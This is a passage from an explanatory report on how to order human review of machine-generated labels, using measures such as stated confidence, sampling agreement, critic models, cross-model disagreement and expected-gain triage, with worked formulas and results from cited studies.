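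*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities for the same answers. Some answers contained no readable number, so a team also has to decide where to put them in the queue. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is smaller in the strongest models but remains. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), most answers had a stated confidence of 90 or more. Among these, OpenAI's model stated about 98 on average and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried in other material.

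Those gaps don't prove that the order is bad. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that most models were overconfident, but that higher confidence generally still meant higher accuracy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives more reason to worry about the order, because the models it examined often gave wrong answers high scores, much as they did right ones. It traces a model's stated confidence to internal components that respond to whichever answer the model has settled on, largely regardless of whether that answer is true. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because two items with the same score would get the same new score.

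The wording of the question changes a model's stated confidence a good deal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty 80% of the time on a numeric scale, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it answered in words. Asking for words may therefore identify more of the doubtful items, though a short list of phrases also produces many ties. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The four confidences should have added up to 100%, but their average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it came from the user. Presenting the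 label as someone else's work is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but lower numbers improve the order of checking only if they fall more for wrong labels than for right ones.

The third approach asks the same question several times and measures agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement with stated confidence on 17 sets of questions, using three open models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When they took several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. They also tried a simple average of confidence and agreement. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting errors.

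| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two samples beat either score alone with eight. Ties are probably part of the reason. Two answers either match or differ, so agreement alone divides the queue into two piles, and stated confidence can then sort the items within each pile. Going from two samples to eight added only 2 to 4 points to the combined score, and every extra sample requires another full chain of reasoning, so two samples look like the better choice for most queues.

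Del and colleagues write that agreement never overtook stated confidence in this range. This is true on average, but at eight samples agreement was ahead on four of the 17 sets (competition mathematics, physics, engineering and law). An earlier comparison, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), found agreement better than both stated confidence and perplexity on every set tested. Differences between the models may explain the conflicting results. When Del and colleagues gave one model the same number of tokens for long reasoning as for short answers, agreement worked much less well with long reasoning. Long reasoning may already have eliminated the alternatives that would have appeared across separate short answers. With any model, agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

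A second model, or *critic*, can instead estimate the chance that the first model's label is wrong. This takes at least one more model call per item, and critics tend to fail by accepting wrong answers. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged whether GPT-5.5's answer was right or wrong 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a critic that accepted every answer would have scored 80.5% without finding a single error. A critic's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the queue it produces, and a team should look at its AUROC or its review efficiency.

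### Replacing the least certain labels

The idea of having people redo a language model's least certain labels goes back at least to *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), in which Wang, Liu and colleagues labeled data with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time. They used the score of the first word it generated as the measure of its certainty. Among the tenth of labels with the highest scores, 95% were right for question types, 90% for news topics and 95% for encyclopedia topics. Labels with low scores were much less accurate. They then replaced the lowest-scoring labels with the ones already in the datasets, which stood in for human relabeling.

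The cost savings of 50% to 96% often cited from this study are for GPT-3 labelling in general, either alone or mixed with human labels, at low budgets. *Double Triangle Annotation* credits them to relabelling the least certain items, which the original does not support. The savings compare the cost of labels that train a smaller model to the same performance. The 96% comes from film-review sentiment, where $1.10 of GPT-3 labels, with no human relabelling, trained a model as well as $27.50 of human labels did. Wang and colleagues give a much more modest example for relabelling itself. On the question types, having people relabel the least certain items instead of random ones raised the trained model's accuracy from 77% to 80% at the same $2.20 budget.

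That result is also about training, so it does not show how many wrong labels people corrected. Wang and colleagues also found that human labels alone worked best when money was plentiful. Later studies examine the corrected labels directly.

Chiaburu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Expert-AI Collaboration for Efficient Soil Horizon Annotation*, tested ordering by uncertainty on photographs of soil. Geologists dig a pit a metre deep, mark where one layer, or *horizon*, ends and the next begins, and assign each horizon to a class. A model called SoilNet does the marking and classifying from photographs. The data contain 3,349 photographs and 13,621 horizons in 99 classes. For a range of budgets, the team sorted 1,364 test samples by uncertainty and replaced SoilNet's least certain outputs with the geologists' recorded answers. They compared each order with the average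 of 100 random orders.

Chiaburu and colleagues tried two review scores for the classes. The first was entropy. The second was the number of candidate labels produced by *conformal prediction*, which uses a separate set of labelled samples to find a probability threshold such that the labels above it include the true one at least 90% of the time. The threshold was about 0.6%, so uncertain horizons could have dozens of candidates. Both scores beat the random order and improved accuracy by similar amounts, which the paper plots as curves without giving numbers. The two scores ranked the samples almost identically, so the conformal version's much better calibration did not improve the review order.

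The results for depth were different. Sorting by the width of the conformal interval around each predicted depth made corrections help more than they did in a random order. The other score measured how much the predicted depth varied over 50 runs of the model with parts of it randomly switched off. Sorting by this score was no better than random at any budget. An uncertainty measure that sounds reasonable can be useless for ordering a queue, so a team should test it on labelled items first.

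The study also shows how to set a cut-off when the number of incoming items is unknown. On the separate labelled samples, the most uncertain 10% had 23 or more candidate labels. Reviewers who check every new item with at least 23 candidates can therefore expect to check about a tenth of the total, as long as the new items resemble the labelled ones. The counts on the test samples had nearly the same distribution as those on the labelled samples.

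Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that *temperature scaling* would fix the calibration of SoilNet's original probabilities without changing the order by entropy. This method divides the machine's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The order stays the same with two labels but can change with more. For example, dividing by 0.5 lowers the entropy of comment A from 0.90 to 0.59 and that of comment B from 0.78 to 0.70, so B moves ahead of A. Anyone who recalibrates a machine with more than two labels should check the order of the queue again afterwards.

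### A critic model on six sets of labels

*ACT as Human* gives the figures needed to calculate review efficiency. GPT-4o labelled six sets of images, tweets and radiology questions, reasoning step by step before each label. A critic model then saw the item and the label, reasoned in the same way, and gave a probability that the label was wrong. Human labels from the datasets replaced the GPT-4o labels that the critic rated most likely to be wrong. The critic was either GPT-4o or one of five other models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

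The budget for each set equaled GPT-4o's error rate on it. Because there are then as many reviews as errors, review efficiency is also the share of all errors that people find. A random order has an expected efficiency equal to the budget. The efficiencies below were calculated from the number of reviews that found nothing wrong. The AUROCs were calculated from the average share of errors found over all budgets, which equals e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC, where e is the error rate.

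| Set | Possible labels | Error rate and budget | AUROC, GPT-4o as critic | Review efficiency, GPT-4o as critic | Review efficiency, best other critic | Joint accuracy, GPT-4o as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 11.5% | 0.82 | about 50% | about 52% | 94% |
| Clothing | 10 | 21.8% | 0.76 | about 50% | about 53% | 89% |
| Car models | 196 | 9.6% | 0.62 | 24% | 34% | 93% |
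| Emotion in tweets | 4 | 18.0% | 0.78 | 48% | 49% | 91% |
| Irony in tweets | 2 | 33.8% | 0.58 | 39% | 53% | 79% |
| Radiology questions | 2 | 30.2% | 0.71 | 57% | 60% | 87% |

On everyday objects, checking in the critic's order found errors more than four times as often as checking in random order would. On irony, GPT-4o's review of its own labels was barely better than random, at 39% against 34%. Using a different critic gave much better results on irony and car models but made little difference on the other four sets. The column for other critics somewhat overstates the results a team could expect, because it uses whichever of the five did best on each set, while a team would have to choose a critic beforehand using a small labelled sample.

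*ACT as Human* says the ideal budget lets people check a share of outputs equal to the error rate, but this would correct every error only if the order were perfect. With GPT-4o as critic, this budget corrected between 24% and 57% of the errors. On most datasets, people would have had to check every output to find all the errors. The headline saving of up to 90% of human costs again applies to training. On most datasets, smaller models trained on the partly corrected labels came within 2 points of models trained on human labels.

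People found 160 errors in 283 reviews of the yes-or-no radiology questions, above the ceiling of one half. All six critics exceeded that ceiling on this set, with between 149 and 170 errors. The ceiling applies to a queue sorted by a calibrated machine's own certainty, but here the order came from a second look at each item after GPT-4o had chosen its answers. For the items at the top of the queue, that second look was right more often than the first answer. Swapping yes and no on all 283 would have corrected 160 answers and made 123 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 69.9% to 73.8% without any human work. Human review raised it much further, to 86.9%, but it would still make sense to use the critic's information to change the labels before building the queue.

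The extra model calls cost little compared with human work. *ACT as Human* puts the cost of labelling 50,000 images with GPT-4o at about $100, or a fifth of a cent each, and a critic that writes answers of similar length would add about the same amount. Having the critic reason before it gave a probability was usually worth the extra tokens. Without that step, GPT-4o's order for irony found an average of 51.5% of errors, barely above the 50% for a random order.

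## Ordering by disagreement

If people check the outputs the machine is least certain about first, they reach its confident errors last. To find those errors sooner, a team can get a second answer to each item from a source that hasn't seen the first, and have people check the items where the two answers differ. The second answer can come from another machine or from a person, and the two options differ greatly in cost.

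### What each comparison costs

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) compares machines' labels with each other, people's labels with machines', and people's labels with each other on the same texts. US foundations and charities report each grant on a tax return with a short purpose, such as "Cancer research". Koomullil wanted to know how much of $126.4 billion in grants to universities was for research. A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled all 121,070 different purpose texts, and three people read a sample of 651.

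Comparing the machines' labels requires only computation, so a team can do it for the whole set before anyone reads anything. The language models gave different labels to 20% of the texts, or about 24,000. That is still far too many to read, so people need a further way to order them, such as by the money at stake. The disputed texts account for only 11% of the dollars, while a single text on which every machine agreed, the word "Education", accounts for $13.9 billion.

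Comparing a person's answers with a machine's requires a human answer for every item compared. Koomullil could make this comparison for only 0.5% of the texts. If nobody has labelled the set, answering every item by hand uses up the labour that selective review is supposed to save. The comparison makes more sense where human labels already exist, or where a person has to answer every item anyway, as in much of medicine.

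Comparing people's answers takes the most human work, because each item needs at least two answers. Koomullil's three readers gave 1,953 answers, disagreed on 152 of the 651 texts, and then settled those together. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist decided every question on which two annotators had not agreed. Researchers mostly use this method to build the reference labels they judge machines against. Disagreement between people shows that an item is hard or that the instructions are unclear, but not that the machine got it wrong. It can still change results a lot. Koomullil's estimate of the research total moved by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval, depending on which reader's labels it used.

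When there are two possible labels and two machines disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose machine A supplies the labels and people check every item on which machine B differs. The machines are equally accurate where they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the items where they disagree. More than half of the checks will therefore find an error only if B is more accurate than A, in which case the team should have used B's labels in the first place. If B is much less accurate, most checks find no error. For example, if A is right on 90% of items, B is right on 70% and their errors are independent, they disagree on 34% of items, and A is wrong on only 21% of those. Checking these items finds errors at twice the rate of random checks and catches 70% of A's errors, but it requires people to check a third of the set, which is a large share.

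### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure for decisions with two options. A person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let h be the average accuracy of a person and m the accuracy of the machine, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three cases:

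- The first person and the machine are both right, with probability hm.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − m)h.
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h)mh.

Adding them gives

Accuracy = hm + h(h + m − 2hm)

The procedure takes 1 + (h + m − 2hm) human answers per item on average, where the term in brackets is the probability that the first person and the machine disagree.

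If a person is right with probability h = 0.80, the machine is right with probability m = 0.85, and all errors are independent, the two disagree on 29% of items. A second person settles those disagreements. Accuracy is then 0.68 + 0.80 × 0.29, or 91.2%, for an average of 1.29 human answers per item. The natural alternative is a majority vote of three people, in which the third answers only if the first two differ. Its accuracy is h² + 2h²(1 − h), or 89.6%, and it needs an average of 2.32 answers per item. The first procedure's accuracy minus the vote's is 2h(1 − h)(m − h), so the first is more accurate whenever the machine is more accurate than the average person.

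Outperforming the machine working alone is harder. The tree overturns the machine's answer only when two people in a row contradict it, so it helps only if those two people are more likely to be right than the machine. That requires the machine's accuracy, m, to be below h²/(h² + (1 − h)²), where h is each person's accuracy. When h is 80%, this threshold is 94.1%.

The tree gets 8.8% of items wrong in this example. The second person settles a disagreement the wrong way on 5.8% of items. The first person and the machine make the same mistake on the other 3% (0.20 × 0.15), and the procedure never sends those items to anyone else.

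That 3% assumes that errors are independent, but people and machines often find the same items hard. Berger and colleagues model this by letting the machine and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer. They measure the resulting agreement with Cohen's kappa, which in this model is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies imply and 1 when they always agree. The table gives results from their formulas for the same accuracies, assuming that kappa between the first person and the machine equals kappa between the two people.

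| Kappa | Sent to a second person | Agreed on and wrong | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of three-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 3.0% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.3 | 20.3% | 7.4% | 86.0% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 10.3% | 83.4% | 82.4% |

The machine alone is right 85% of the time in every row, so at a kappa of 0.5 the two people make the result worse. The workload also halves between the first row and the last. A team that sees few disagreements might conclude that its judges are accurate when they are making the same mistakes.

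Berger and colleagues tested the tree on answers that people had given in six earlier studies, by recombining those answers with a machine's.

| Task | Cases | People | Machine | Gain over three-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 points |
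| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online recruits | Video classifier | 7.9 points |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 online recruits | Formula using age and past crimes | 2.3 points |
| World events, forecasting competition | 52 | 111 online recruits | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online recruits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers than the majority vote, and it beat votes of up to 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on all six tasks, even rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than one person. The formulas with correlated errors predict this result in all six cases.

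Judging by these six cases, a team that only wants accurate labels would do better to use the machine and spend the human hours elsewhere. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree where the law or public trust requires a person to approve every decision. Their example is mammography, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each image. With the tree, a machine would do one of the two readings, and a second radiologist would be called only when the machine and the first radiologist disagree.

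Whether this saves money also depends on the cost of settling a conflict. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) compares ways of reading patients' data in clinical trials. With two human readers, 48.9% of patients needed an arbitrator, and when an AI model replaced the second reader, 59.8% did. In a third arrangement, a second human read the data only if the first disagreed with the AI, and 39.2% of patients needed an arbitrator. If an ordinary reading costs 1 and an arbitration costs a, the three arrangements cost 2 + 0.489a, 1 + 0.598a and 1.598 + 0.392a per patient, in that order. Replacing the second reader is cheapest until an arbitration costs about 2.9 times as much as a reading. Above that, it is cheaper to bring in a second reader before an arbitrator.

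### Rechecking labels that people have already given

When people have already labelled a dataset, comparing their labels with a machine's takes no new human work. The human labels are now the ones being checked for errors, so an item moves up the queue, not down, when the machine is sure of a different label.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, gave this idea a formula. They train a classifier on the existing labels, errors included, and score each item as

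Review score = −ln p(existing label) − H

where p is the classifier's probability and H is the entropy of all its probabilities. The first part is large when the classifier finds the existing label unlikely. Subtracting the entropy moves ambiguous items down, because people may need several votes to agree on them, and each vote uses up budget.

Suppose two photographs carry the label "cat". The classifier gives the first a probability of 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for deer, and gives the second 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48. Cat is slightly less likely for the second photograph, so the first part of its score is higher, at 3.22 against 3.00. Subtracting the entropy lowers the second photograph's score to 2.39 and the first's to 2.60, so the first photograph, which looks plainly like a dog, ranks higher.

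Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the relabelling on everyday photographs and chest X-rays, drawing each new label from the answers real annotators had given or from radiologists' recorded confidence. The photographs started with 15% of labels wrong and the X-rays with 12.7%. To reach 90% correct, random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as their basic classifier did for the photographs, and 3 times as many for the X-rays. In another test, they made 40% of the labels wrong and relabelled a tenth of the images. Of the labels selected, 97.5% were wrong when the added errors were unrelated to the images, and 86.8% were wrong when the errors depended on the images, as real ones do.

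They also tried BALD, a score developed for active learning that is high where different plausible versions of the classifier disagree with one another. A model trained on the cleaned labels did about as well with either score (68.3% against 68.4% accuracy). But BALD led to far fewer corrections than the score based on disagreement between a model and the existing label, because it picks items near the border between two classes, and those items often have the right label. *ActiveLab* (2023), which covers relabelling by several annotators, traces the use of disagreement within a committee of models to work from 1992.

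Later projects have used the same approach on other data. In *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, people rechecked the 24,997 video frames on which a group of models conflicted most with the existing labels. Language models can now find such conflicts without being trained on the dataset. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers reread 46 records on which OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o had differed from the human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 conflicts (29%) and 13 of GPT-4o's 31 (42%). Nobody reread the records on which the models and the annotators agreed, so the number of errors they shared is unknown.

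Ordering helps less when a large share of the items contain errors, as in some well-known test sets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines two sets of English sentences translated into formal logic. About 42% of the items checked in each contained an error, and language models scored 11 to 23 points higher once the answers were corrected. The paper also describes a system that directs people to likely errors. At that error rate, checking in a perfect order would find about 2.4 times as many errors per check as checking in a random order.

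Two verdicts can conflict without either being a mistake. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, reviewers first gave their own verdict. If it differed from the reference verdict, they saw the case again with the reasoning behind the reference. They could then change their verdict, keep it, or mark both readings as defensible. A relabelling project without that last option forces a single answer onto items that don't have one and counts some legitimate differences of judgment as corrections.

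Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on consistent mistakes can learn them. If annotators always mistook one disease for another, the classifier would give the wrong label a high probability, and those items would go to the bottom of the queue. Using several different models helps only if they haven't all learned the same mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabels the ImageNet validation images from scratch, found that people working with a language model did better than either alone. It also warns that judging labels by whether models agree on them can build the models' biases into the test used for later models.

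### People as judges of conflicting machine outputs

*Double Triangle Annotation* gives people only the items on which machines disagree. The task is to copy names, diploma years, addresses and consultation hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies transcribe each page. The system accepts a field if both transcriptions match; otherwise, a person compares them with the page and decides. A separate pair of models, with its own human judge, does the same work, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

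The main test used a page with 76 doctors and about 380 fields. The final reviewer was also the judge for the second pair, so the two stages were not fully independent.

| Stage | Word error rate before | Fields a person decided | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL | 8.7% and 4.4% | 70 | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 | 6.9% and 14.1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| Comparison of the two results | 3.0% and 0.8% | 16 | 0.3% |

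That makes 186 human decisions, or about one for every two fields. Part of the first judge's 3.0% comes from one doctor's entry that the judge accidentally left blank. Comparison with the other pair exposed the mistake, a check that a single pair of models with one judge would not have provided.

The method assumes that two different models rarely make the same mistake. If errors are independent, the chance that both models in the first pair are wrong about a field is at most the product of their error rates, 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%. The paper uses error rates for words in place of rates for fields. Multiplying by the corresponding product for the second pair gives about 0.004%, or 0.014 expected errors in 380 fields, but the final text contained two errors.

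Both errors came from print that was hard to read. In one, the accent on the name Douvillé had faded to a dot. Three of the four models dropped it and the fourth missed the entry altogether. The final reviewer saw the conflict between the blank entry and "Douville", and accepted the name without its accent. In the other, the reference text has "Taibout", broken across two lines by a hyphen. Claude, Qwen and Llama all wrote "Taitbout", even though they come from different suppliers, and so did the judge settling the conflict between Llama and Grok. The two results then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the field. The paper attributes the error to the hyphen, but the word is part of the doctor's address and Paris has a rue Taitbout, so the models may have substituted a street name from their training data.

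On a larger scale, the method produced a set of 13,595 fields with about one human decision for every three. This ratio makes the method look more efficient than it is, because the team had kept only 60 of 210 columns of print, mainly those on which the models agreed well. The team then checked one randomly chosen accepted field from each of the 60 columns and found no errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, more than ten times the calculated 0.4%.

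### When disagreement beats certainty

Two sources can each be sure and still disagree, which their certainty alone doesn't show. Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and two calibrated machines make independent errors. For one comment, the first machine puts the chance of toxicity at 95% and the second puts it at 5%. These estimates cancel out, so the first machine's label has a 50% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. For another comment, both machines put the chance of toxicity at 55%, which together leaves a 40% chance that the label is wrong. A queue that starts with the labels the first machine is least certain about would put the second comment first, but the first comment is the better one to check because its label is more likely to be wrong.

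Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to find such conflicts. A second model reads the first model's answer without writing one of its own, and the review score is the perplexity calculated from the second model's token probabilities:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability the second model gives token t. In the paper's example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives that year a low probability.

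On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The difference was largest when the first model was OLMo. OLMo's entropy was no better than a random order, at 0.503, while Qwen's perplexity on OLMo's answers reached 0.896. Qwen was also right more often than OLMo (72% against 56%), so a team with both would do better to use Qwen's labels instead of OLMo's. Across all pairs, however, a larger gap in accuracy between the two models did not go with a higher AUROC.

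The result reversed for some pairs on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A Llama model's own perplexity detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen's perplexity on the same answers. A second model may have high perplexity on a correct answer if it hasn't learned the fact. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so neither result is much evidence about the strongest current models. Gorbett and Jana also note that having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two works better, but takes ten to a hundred times as much compute per item.

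*FORUM* (2026) compares several models' answers on the task of finding the object in a picture that a phrase describes. When a model gave the same answer each time it was asked but the other models contradicted it, it was right 33.3% of the time. Answers given by just one of three models were right 31% of the time, compared with 60% for answers given by two and 85% for answers given by all three. The number of models that agree is therefore a useful review score, but 15% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

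Using variants of a single model as the two judges takes less compute but is less informative. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of a small model stored at different numerical precision. Their disagreement added little information beyond the model's own certainty. Asking again with the answer options reordered added more. With a very low-precision copy, one measure of disagreement was worse than a random order (an AUROC of 0.41), because the copy's answers were almost random and differed most from the original's when the original was confident.

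### When machines share a mistake

Agreement is weaker evidence the more alike the judges are. In *FORUM*, the correlation between errors was 0.63 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, though neither company has publicly stated any connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their mistakes, so better models may make fewer errors, but comparing their answers may miss a larger share of those errors.

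The assumption of independence failed badly on Koomullil's grant texts. All three language models differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. With three labels to choose from, the models didn't always give the same wrong one, but a calculation like the one in *Double Triangle Annotation* would still have been far too optimistic.

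A model's agreement with itself is even less reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers matched. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and, by the same figures, in about 65% of the rest. Checking the inconsistent answers first would therefore beat checking at random, but most of the errors would remain among the consistent answers. In a smaller comparison, Claude models also made some of GPT's confident mistakes more often than chance would explain.

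Shared mistakes harm a majority vote more than they harm a review queue. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study's conclusion that polling models does not help is right for choosing a label automatically. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on at least 7.9% of all questions the best model was wrong and another model was right. If people checked every question on which any model disagreed with the best one, they would see at least 83% of its errors. They might have to check many questions to do so, because with 15 models, at least one may also disagree on a large share of the questions that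 the best model got right.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as a strong reason to check it. In its own tests, a wrong translation had already passed as correct. The team then tried a second model, only because it was cheaper, and the two models' outputs differed on that one unit.

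## Ordering by expected gain when reviewers also err

Low certainty and disagreement both help a team find labels that are probably wrong, but checking such a label only helps if the reviewer is more likely than the machine to get it right. Suppose people have time to check one of two items. On item A, the machine and the reviewer are each right 55% of the time. On item B, the machine is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 95%. A queue that puts the least certain item first starts with A. But checking A leaves the expected number of right labels at 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.25, the same as with no review, while checking B raises it to 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.50.

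The *expected gain* from reviewing item x is h(x) − m(x), where h(x) is the probability that the reviewer answers correctly and m(x) is the probability that the machine does. The expected gain is 0 for item A and 0.25 for item B.

### Why the largest gains should come first

Suppose people can check k items, every review costs the same, and checking one item doesn't change anyone's accuracy on another. Let R be the set of items they check. The expected number of right labels is then

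Σ m(x) over items outside R + Σ h(x) over items in R = Σ m(x) over all items + Σ [h(x) − m(x)] over items in R

The first sum on the right is the same for every choice of R, so only the total gain in R matters. If R contained an item with a smaller gain than some item outside it, swapping the two would increase the total. The best choice is therefore the k items with the largest expected gains, leaving out any with a negative gain. Dividing the equation by the number of items gives the earlier identity for joint accuracy.

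Ordering by certainty matches ordering by expected gain if reviewer accuracy is the same on every item, because h(x) − m(x) then falls as m(x) rises. The orders also match if reviewers do worse on items where the machine is less accurate, as long as their accuracy drops by less than the machine's. For example, if reviewers are right 90% of the time where the machine is right 80%, and 80% where the machine is right 50%, the gains are 0.10 and 0.30, so the less certain items still come first. The order reverses for A and B because the reviewer is 40 points worse on A than on B, but the machine is only 15 points worse.

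Even when the reviewer's mistakes don't change the order, they affect when to stop checking. A reviewer who is right on 90% of items of every kind lowers accuracy wherever the machine is right more often than that. The same thing happened in the earlier example where Gemma took over half of a small language model's answers.

Many annotation methods assume that experts never err. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) trains a network to predict where the machine will be wrong and sends those items to experts, whose labels it treats as correct. With h(x) fixed at 1, the expected gain is the machine's chance of error. The method also favours items that would help retrain the machine, so it combines active learning with correction.

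### Several opinions on fewer cases

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used the difference between human and machine error to decide who should handle each case. They also allowed several people to look at the same case. In their framework, a planner divides the items into a set S that only the machine labels and a set T that people label. Item x in T gets k_x human opinions out of a total of B. If g(x) is the machine's expected error and f(x, k) is the expected error of k people together, the planner minimizes

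Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k_x) over T, subject to Σ k_x ≤ B

To simplify this, Raghu and colleagues gave every item in T the same number of opinions, k. They then sorted the items by a *triage score*, f(x, k) − g(x), and left those with the highest scores to the machine. When error means the chance of a wrong label, and h(x) now means the accuracy of k people together, this score is the negative of the expected gain. Sorting by lowest triage score first therefore gives the same queue as sorting by largest expected gain first.

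Leaving easy items to the machine lets people give several opinions on each hard one. Suppose there are 300 items with two possible labels, and people can give 300 opinions in total. Each person is right 80% of the time on any item, and their errors are independent. The machine is right on 60% of the 100 hard items and 98% of the 200 easy ones.

| Arrangement | Human opinions | Expected accuracy |
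|---|---|---|
| One person labels every item | 300 | 80.0% |
| Machine labels every item | 0 | 85.3% |
| One person labels each hard item, machine the rest | 100 | 92.0% |
| Majority of three people labels each hard item, machine the rest | 300 | 95.2% |

Extra opinions help much less on items where people are close to guessing. With two labels, going from one opinion to a majority of three adds h(1 − h)(2h − 1) to accuracy. That is 9.6 points when h is 0.80 but 2.5 points when h is 0.55, as on item A. If people are wrong more often than right, taking a majority lowers accuracy.

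### The test on eye photographs

Raghu and colleagues tested this on diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina and can cause blindness. An image classifier decided from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the patient needed a specialist. The reference answer was a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the classifier about 4%. Dividing the photographs between doctors and the classifier cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

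The doctors were less accurate than the classifier on average, but they were less likely to err on about 5% of the photographs. They could also concentrate their opinions on the photographs the classifier didn't handle. The study used grades that doctors had already given, so it did not test how they would perform on a queue of mostly hard photographs.

The 3.5% might not be achievable in practice. Raghu and colleagues attribute it to "optimal triage" but don't specify whether that means sorting by predicted or true error rates. They tried both, and the true rates gave clearly better results. A team can't know the true rates before it checks the photographs, so if the 3.5% comes from sorting by true rates, it is an upper limit.

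They trained two small neural networks on the classifier's internal description of each photograph to predict the error rates. One predicted where the classifier's decision would differ from the doctors' grades, and the other predicted where doctors would differ from each other. Because the second network measures disagreement instead of error, a photograph that nearly all doctors misread in the same way would count as easy.

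Sorting by the classifier's own p(1 − p) also beat both the classifier and the doctors working alone, though the two networks did better. This comparison doesn't show how much the estimate of human error contributed, because the networks also gave a new estimate of the classifier's error.

The framework also found large groups of photographs on which the classifier made no mistakes. Averaged over three training runs, these groups held 35% of the photographs when sorted by p(1 − p) and 44% when sorted by the predicted difference. The groups were smaller on a second collection, where half of the doctors' grades served as the reference answer. In one of the three runs there, sorting by the predicted difference put two errors near the start, which cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%. The size of an error-free group is a fragile measure because it depends on where a single error falls.

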